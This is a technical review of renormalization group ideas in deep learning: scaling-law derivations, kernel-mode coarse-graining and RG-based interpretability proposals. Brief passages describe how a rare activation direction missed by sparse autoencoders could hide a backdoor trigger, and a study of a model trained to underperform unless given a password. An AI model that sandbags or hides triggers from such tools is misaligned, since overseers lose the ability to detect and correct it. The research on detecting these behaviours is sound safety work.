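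Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, chose a scale with a direct bearing on learning. They rank the modes of a trained network's output by kernel eigenvalue, with small eigenvalues in the role of short wavelengths. Starting from the smallest, they average over the modes that the network cannot learn, a thin band at a time. If the modes are approximately Gaussian, each band changes only one number in the description of the remaining modes:

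κ_new = κ + (sum of the removed eigenvalues).

The unlearnable modes still contribute to the output, but the data do not determine them, so they act as extra label noise for the learnable modes. The procedure stops at the first learnable mode, so the amount of data sets the IR end of the flow.

For example, when λ_k = 1/k², κ = 0.1 and P = 100, ignoring the unlearnable modes puts the threshold at an eigenvalue of 0.001, near mode 32. Counting them as noise raises κ to about 0.136 and moves the threshold to about mode 27.

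Howard and colleagues note that an earlier calculation without RG gave a similar correction. Their method goes further when the removed modes depend on the retained ones, because the added noise then varies from input to input. They tested this on a fifth-degree polynomial that their kernel could not learn at all according to the standard theory. As they predicted, regressions on sets of 100 points still produced a small linear component. With a removed eigenvalue of 0.1 and a noise variance of 400, the formula gives a slope of at most 0.03, for a target whose typical size is about 11.

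This is coarse-graining with an explicit rule that preserves the behaviour of the learnable modes. It has no rescaling step, so it cannot define fixed points or exponents.

### From a spectrum to a scaling law

In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) added the missing step and applied the result to neural scaling laws, the power laws that relate a model's loss to its size, data or compute. They assume that the kernel's eigenvalues fall as k^(−1−α) and the squared strengths y_k² of the patterns in the target fall as k^(−1−β).

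The scaling law for data then takes two steps. Setting λ_k = κ/P puts the learnability threshold at

k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)).

The network misses most of what lies beyond this mode, so the loss is roughly the sum of y_k² over k > k_P. That sum is proportional to k_P^(−β), which gives

bias loss ∝ P^(−β/(1+α)).

At α = 0.2 and β = 0.3 the exponent is −0.25, so halving the bias loss, which is the error of the average prediction, takes 16 times as much data. Random variation among trained networks adds a variance loss, which falls more slowly, as P^(−α/(1+α)), or about P^(−0.17), and eventually dominates the total.

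None of this requires RG. RG is used when the modes interact, either because the network has finite width or because the loss contains a fourth power of the error. Peraza Coppola and colleagues represent both effects by a term proportional to the square of the total squared error, with a coupling U. Each RG step removes the highest modes and then multiplies the indices of the remaining modes by a factor ℓ, so that they fill the original range again.

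In an ordinary field theory, such a step multiplies a coupling by a fixed power of ℓ, but here no single power works. The interaction pairs modes with the same number, and rescaling spreads neighbouring modes from one unit apart to ℓ units apart. The average error varies smoothly from mode to mode, so the wider spacing contributes a factor of ℓ. Random fluctuations are independent in each mode, so terms that involve them lack this factor. As a result, the same coupling grows at different rates in different parts of the calculation, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues replace the single power with a range, which they call a scaling interval. In the case they treat most fully, β = 1 + α, the interval runs from 2β − 1 to 2β, or from 1.4 to 2.4 for α = 0.2. Both ends are positive, so the interaction is relevant and grows towards the IR.

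Even so, the interaction's effect fades as the amount of data increases. The flow starts at the finest modes and stops at the learnability threshold. More data move the threshold towards finer modes, so the flow stops earlier and the interaction grows less. Two networks with different values of U therefore become more alike as P increases, and both approach the Gaussian process, which is the form of universality the paper establishes.

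The leading correction can shrink very slowly relative to the Gaussian result. At α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the paper's formulas give a relative correction that scales as P^(−1/6), so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that the corrections may be significant at any realistic P.

### Testing the theory, and transferring settings

Despite their paper's title, Peraza Coppola and colleagues simulated a linear model. They trained it with a fourth-power term in the loss, on artificial data built to have the assumed power laws. They measured the average error in each mode and compared it with the predictions of RG, the Gaussian process and a standard first-order correction to the Gaussian process. RG was the most accurate, and its remaining deviations lay mostly near the learnability threshold. Their plot of loss against P compares theoretical curves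 with one another, and they did not measure a scaling law in simulation.

They also tested a form of hyperparameter transfer, which means working out one system's settings from those of a system of a different size. They trained a model on 1,000 samples with κ ≈ 3.98 and U = 0.05, which puts the threshold at mode 100. Training on 500 samples with the same settings gave larger errors after they adjusted for sample size. They then used the RG equations to average over the upper 500 modes of the larger system, which gave new values of κ and U for the smaller one. With these values, the two systems' errors matched in the modes they shared.

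Part of this match is expected because, without interactions, the theory depends on P and κ only through P/κ, so halving κ exactly compensates for halving the data. RG gives the further adjustment that the interaction requires. The test also used strong regularization, where the theory predicts the same error on training data as on new data, so it does not show that a network can generalize equally well from half the samples. Practitioners usually want to carry settings from a narrow network to a wide one, which Peraza Coppola and colleagues leave to future work.

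### Where the power law comes from

Other theories obtain scaling laws from the same ingredients without RG. Bahri and co-authors (2024) and Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) studied random feature models, among others. In a random feature model, the features are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the final linear layer. When the kernel's spectrum follows a power law, so does the loss. RG therefore isn't needed for the leading exponent, but it provides a systematic way to calculate how interactions change the result and to relate systems of different sizes.

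All of these accounts assume the power law in the data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues show that the eigenvalues computed from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, roughly follow a power law, which supports the assumption but does not explain why the power law holds. Their theory also covers only weakly non-linear networks, in which interactions are a small correction to a Gaussian process.

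Work from 2026 has not explained why the data have a power-law spectrum. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) finds that a random layer inherits the exponent of its input data, although the computed spectra flatten slowly with depth. This explains how a power law already in the data persists inside a network. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) studies how learning proceeds over time and also assumes power-law eigenvalues. *Spectral Reach* (2026) lists both the nature of the power law and the role of feature learning as open questions.

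### Exponents measured in trained networks

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) works outside the wide-network limit, fitting an RG transformation to trained networks. It studies grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to generalize. Neurons have no natural spatial order, so the researchers used second derivatives of the loss to arrange them in a chain. They then merged adjacent neurons into blocks and fitted the relation between the couplings before and after merging. They treated training time as inverse temperature.

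The fitted transformation has two relevant directions, which yield five critical exponents through standard scaling relations. The exponents agree with direct measurements on the trained networks to within 1 to 10 percent, but these are not five independent confirmations because all five exponents derive from the same two directions. A stronger check compared seven versions of the task that differed in size. It gave the correlation-length exponent without using the fitted transformation, and the result agreed with the transformation's value to within 3 percent.

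## Renormalization as a way to interpret trained networks

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network does by its internal structure. A language model turns each token (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at every layer. Researchers can read every number, much as they can read every spin in a simulation of a magnet, but the full list explains little. Since 2025, a group of physicists and AI safety researchers has proposed using RG to find a better summary.

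### Sparse autoencoders and feature splitting

Single neurons are poor units for explaining a network because many respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as few features are active at once.

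A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that searches for these directions. From an activation vector x it computes f = ReLU(Wx + b), where f has many more entries than x, and then rebuilds x as x̂ = Df + c. Training minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of f to zero. Each column of D is a candidate feature, which researchers label by looking at the text that activates it.

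Greenspan and colleagues consider SAE-style methods the most scalable tools of this kind, but they list serious limits. Different training runs can produce different features, and nothing guarantees that the model computes with the features an SAE finds. Features also split as the SAE grows, so a small SAE may have one feature for "scientist" where a larger one has separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The list of features therefore depends on the SAE's size, and no size is obviously right.

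Greenspan and colleagues compare feature splitting to an RG flow, in which quantities that coincide at a coarse scale separate at a finer one. The comparison is loose, because SAEs of different sizes usually come from separate training runs and no rule derives the small one from the large one. Matryoshka SAEs come closer to an RG flow because they nest smaller dictionaries of features inside larger ones, and the small dictionaries tend to learn the coarse features. Greenspan and colleagues still say that a setting such as SAE size is not itself the scale they are looking for.

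### Implicit and explicit renormalization

The proposals began at PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, which collected its posts on the subject in *Renormalizing interpretability*. In early 2025, *Renormalization Redux* pointed out that a network can reach the same output through a huge number of feature pathways, many of which cancel one another. It suggested that renormalization could remove the noise and leave the pathways that matter.

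In their March 2025 roadmap, Lauren Greenspan, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira distinguished implicit from explicit renormalization, a distinction that organizes the later work. Implicit renormalization is coarse-graining that a network does itself, during training or while processing an input. Explicit renormalization is coarse-graining that an analyst applies to the trained network, and an SAE is an early, crude example. They also proposed a test: an interpretation has recovered the network's abstraction if the analyst's coarse description lies on the same RG flow as the network's own representations. Otherwise, the analyst has either added human concepts or lost structure. The test requires knowing both flows, and the roadmap did not provide either.

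The 2026 paper by Greenspan and colleagues restates the requirement in terms of cutoffs. A trained network resolves structure in its data only down to some level of detail, its implicit cutoff, which may show up as a sharp drop in the eigenvalues of its kernel. The analyst's tool has an explicit cutoff, such as the number of features in an SAE. If the explicit cutoff is finer than the implicit one, the tool's output will include details that the network never learned.

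### The guarantee

In this framework, a coarse-graining scheme takes a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, and one or more observables, each with an error budget. An observable might be accuracy on a task or the output of a probe for dangerous behaviour. The scheme returns a smaller set of features, ranks them by their contribution to the observables, and bounds the effect of everything it leaves out.

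That bound is what Greenspan and colleagues mean by separation of scales. Let c be the retained part of the network's state, d the discarded part and X the observable. The guarantee they want is

|X(c, d + δ) − X(c, d)| ≤ ε for every allowed change δ.

Requiring this on every input is much stronger than requiring accuracy on average. Suppose the activation along a direction is zero except on one input in a million, where it is 10. Its mean square is 10² × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0001, so a method that ranks directions by how much they vary will discard it. If X responds to it with weight 1, X still changes by 10 on that one input. Dropping such a direction barely raises an SAE's average reconstruction error, so training may not preserve it, although it could be the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

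Generic bounds are too weak to help. If each of 30 layers can at most double a disturbance, we can conclude only that it grows by a factor of at most 2³⁰, about a billion. A useful scheme would have to show that disturbances in the discarded directions shrink.

Greenspan and colleagues hope to get this from a property they call hierarchical conditional independence, which means that, given the coarse variables, fine details in one region have little influence on distant regions. The Ising chain has this property exactly, because given the odd-numbered spins, each even-numbered spin depends only on its two neighbours. Nobody has shown that a language model has anything similar. Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic version of the bound is achievable and treat the strict version as an ideal. They expect guarantees to hold first in toy models and say the guarantees may weaken in realistic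 ones.

They do not expect universality or critical points in networks generally, and they anticipate "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence" with physics. They warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour. They also concede that the rescaling step is missing, because quantities in a network have no units and the principles that would replace units are "currently unknown". A "relevant" feature here is therefore one that contributes to a chosen observable rather than one that grows under repeated steps. The paper proposes a toy model of renormalization and a general-purpose tool as future work.

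### Abstraction as information at a distance

Any such scheme needs a criterion for what to keep. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, offers one. It defines an abstraction of some variables as a summary that keeps all the information relevant to variables far away. For a gas, the positions and velocities of the molecules matter nearby, but at a distance only a few quantities such as pressure and temperature do. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* gives an equivalent definition based on redundancy. For example, one can learn a gear's rotation speed from many different patches of its metal and use it to predict the motion of the other patches.

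*Natural Abstractions* summarizes the natural abstraction hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. If the hypothesis is true, the abstractions inside a network should resemble human concepts, which would make networks easier to interpret.

Wentworth's criterion is close to that of Koch-Janusz and Ringel, who chose block spins to maximise information about a distant environment. In the Ising chain, a block influences the spins to its left only through its leftmost spin, so that spin contains all the block's information about that side. At K = 1 its correlation with a spin ten sites away is 0.762¹⁰, or about 0.066, which corresponds to about 0.003 bits of information. The information decays with distance, as the flow to K = 0 implies. *Information loss under coarse graining* (Raju, Machta and Sethna, 2018) measures the difference between two models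 by how easily they can be distinguished from data, and shows that RG preserves information about relevant parameters.

Ari Brill of Principles of Intelligence, a former astrophysicist, argues that the gas is a misleading example because it has a single natural summary and no useful levels in between. A realistic situation may have a huge number of equally valid abstractions, which concern different observables at different levels of detail. An agent with limited resources learns only the few that serve its goals, so two systems in the same world could learn different concepts. RG-based interpretability faces the same difficulty, because the correct summary depends on the choice of observables.

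### Results from PIRAMID

In 2026, Principles of Intelligence launched PIRAMID, a research division that applies statistical physics to interpretability. *Introducing PIRAMID* describes three teams, led by Vaintrob on learning theory, Andrew Mack on interpretability tools and Brill on synthetic data. Their working assumption is that relevant structure does not sit at one fixed level of description.

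The result closest to the 2026 agenda comes from work on the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly a network's outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in its weights. The progress report *PIRAMID* describes tests on small networks that had learned modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face) using an algorithm researchers already knew. The kernel's leading eigenmodes matched the periodic functions that the algorithm uses, and the match improved fastest around the time the networks began to generalize. Removing the corresponding directions from the weights cut accuracy far more than removing the same number of random directions. In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, the eigenmodes matched known grammatical features better than a standard analysis of the activations did.

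Keeping the leading eigenmodes and dropping the rest is an explicit coarse-graining rule, and the removal test shows that the retained modes matter. But the guarantee concerns the discarded modes, and PIRAMID reports no bound on their influence. A comparison with SAEs on larger models has not yet been done.

A second method, causal perturbative elicitation, searches for small weight changes that have large effects on behaviour. With fewer than 64 prompts, it recovered 85 percent of the performance of a 70-billion-parameter model trained to underperform unless given a password. It may prove the more useful of the two methods, but it involves no coarse-graining, so its success is not evidence for RG.

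Brill's team builds synthetic datasets with a known hierarchy, so researchers can check whether a tool recovers it. Each dataset consists of fractal clusters, and a tree of hidden variables divides every cluster into smaller ones. The team trained a network on this data and tried to read the hidden variables from its activations with linear probes, which are weighted sums. The probes worked better on the activations than on the raw input, but the advantage was smaller for the larger branches of the tree. This fits the idea that coarse structure is already visible in the input. The team plans to test whether the network uses these variables, compare them with SAE features, and study how they relate to Wentworth's natural abstractions.

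### An experiment with a known correlation length

Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, looked for implicit renormalization in networks simple enough to control. Their data came from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for each token depend only on the previous token. Correlations in a chain fall off over a length ξ = −1/ln|λ₂|, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of probabilities. The Ising chain is the two-token case, with λ₂ = tanh K. They used two chains, each with 16 different tokens and sequences of 64. One had λ₂ ≈ 0.44 and a correlation length of about 1.2 tokens, and the other had λ₂ ≈ 0.86 and a length of about 6.7.

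The networks had six residual layers, each of which adds a correction to its input. They had no attention, the mechanism by which language models pass information between positions. During training, Haggi-Mani and Rish replaced 15 percent of the tokens with zeros and scored the networks only on their predictions at those positions.

They then fed in unmasked sequences and measured the effective rank of the activations at each layer. The effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value of the activation matrix divided by the sum of all the singular values. It ranges from 1 for a single direction to 16 for sixteen equally strong directions. Before training, the rank was between 15 and 16 at every layer. After training on the short-range chain, it fell from 14.4 at the input to 7.6 after the second layer, 3.4 after the third and 1.7 at the end, an 8.4-fold reduction. The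 rank after the third layer was still near 8 at step 8,000 of the 10,000 training steps, then fell sharply to 3.4. For the long-range chain, the rank stayed between about 8 and 11 across the layers, with no overall reduction.

The result depended on how it was measured. When Haggi-Mani and Rish first averaged each sequence into one vector, the long-range chain also showed a 6.5-fold reduction. They attributed this to the data, because a slowly changing chain stays on a few tokens and its averages therefore cluster.

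They also measured how much the pattern of similarities between activations changed from one layer to the next, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1.

| Chain | 0→1 | 1→2 | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range | 0.253 | 0.266 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.077 |
| Long-range | 0.074 | 0.560 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.383 |

For the long-range chain, nearly all the change happened at two transitions. Haggi-Mani and Rish interpret the layers where little changed as a fixed point and conclude that the network shows the outcome of an RG flow rather than the flow itself. They interpret the difference in rank as an instance of RG's relevance criterion, with the network keeping only what is relevant to prediction.

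The set-up rules out this reading of the rank. Without attention, the network processes each position separately. Its input at every scored position is zero, so its best guess is always the overall frequency of each token. Information about the visible tokens therefore cannot improve prediction for either chain. Haggi-Mani and Rish acknowledge that the network cannot use context, but still conclude that it preserves what is relevant to the task.

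The correlation length does not affect the network either. Shuffling the tokens within every sequence would eliminate the correlation length but leave the training signal and the rank measurement statistically unchanged. The two chains do differ in their token frequencies, which are nearly uniform in the short-range chain and concentrated on a few tokens in the long-range one. A fair test would hold these frequencies fixed. For example, the short-range chain could repeat its current token three-quarters of the time and otherwise follow its old rule. This would raise λ₂ to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.44 = 0.86, the value for the long-range chain, without changing the frequencies.

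Part of the fall in rank may come from training adding the same vector to every token's activations, which can happen because training adjusts the layers only for an input of zero. Effective rank does not subtract the average, so a strong shared vector lowers it even if the tokens remain as distinct as before. For example, if one of sixteen directions becomes 160 times as strong as each of the others, the rank falls to 1.7. The reported fall in rank at the input, from 16.0 to 14.4 during training, is also hard to explain, because the input weights multiply zeros at every scored position and should never change.

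The quiet layers are weak evidence of a fixed point, because any residual layer that adds little leaves its input almost unchanged. In the short-range network, the middle transitions were also quiet from the start of training. An RG fixed point requires couplings and repeated use of the same step, but the experiment defines no couplings and each layer has its own weights. Haggi-Mani and Rish propose perturbing the input along each eigenvector of the chain and measuring how fast the disturbance decays from layer to layer. This could yield exponents, but only in a network that can use context.

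### Objections and replies

A field theorist commenting on *Renormalization Redux* objected that the post never named a regulator, the device (often a cutoff) that physicists use to remove the troublesome part of a calculation before they renormalize. The reply was that the blocking rule does this job on a lattice, and that passing a distribution through one layer is the corresponding operation in Roberts and Yaida's theory. The reply also named two candidate cutoffs, the ratio of depth to width and a limit set by the data, but left open how they fit together. This answers the objection for wide networks near initialization, but trained language models still lack an identified regulator.

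Locality raises a similar problem. Physical interactions mostly connect neighbours, while attention can connect any two tokens in a text. Greenspan and colleagues accept that a poor choice of what counts as "near" could produce cryptic descriptions full of long-range interactions, much as decimation does on the square lattice. They hope that several choices will lead to the same coarse description, as often happens in physics. *Information Bottleneck for Data-driven Renormalization without Locality*, a conference abstract, instead infers nearness from data, treating components as close when they share a lot of information.

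Researchers also disagree about which end of the flow is the UV and which is the IR. Brill objected to the roadmap's direction, arguing that the input should be the UV end and the output the IR end, because a network generalizes by discarding irrelevant detail. According to the reply, this is right for inference, but training runs the other way, from a simple description to a richer one, and inference can also be seen as refinement. In the literature on learning from data, Howard and colleagues put the learnable modes at the IR end, while in the Bayesian renormalization of Berman, Klinger and Stapleton the IR theory is a random network with unlearnable modes. The labels are a convention, but the direction of a flow determines what each step discards, so schemes with different directions will give different interpretations.

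Another commenter asked what the method would reveal about a tiger, given complete chemical measurements of its body. Coarse-graining might recover the tiger's overall thermodynamics but miss its organs, and the parts of a trained network may differ just as much. The authors replied that they do not want to assume uniformity, and gave semiconductors as an example. Physicists treat the regular crystal as a background, the nearest few impurities as individual objects and the distant ones as noise. Similarly, an analyst could describe a few circuits in detail and renormalize everything else. This plan is reasonable, but the analyst must already know which circuits to single out, and finding them is the hard part of interpretability.

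Early successes may also be partly due to the choice of data. *Renormalization Redux* notes that Berman and co-authors improved predictions on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by renormalizing the infinite-width theory. It says the result is unlikely to extend to harder tasks, because Gaussian methods, which capture only correlations between pairs of variables, already learn MNIST well. The same caution applies to an image encoder by Berman, Klinger and Stapleton, which produced recognizable MNIST digits from correlations among at most three points.

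A further comment on the post held that nothing inside a network determines what matters. Judging importance by the effect on the next token would retain too much, because a digression that eventually returns to the topic changes many tokens but perhaps nothing important. People care about the effect on the world, which the network's internals do not contain. The 2026 paper in effect accepts this point by requiring the analyst to supply the observables and the error budget, so any guarantee would cover only the behaviours that someone had thought to measure.
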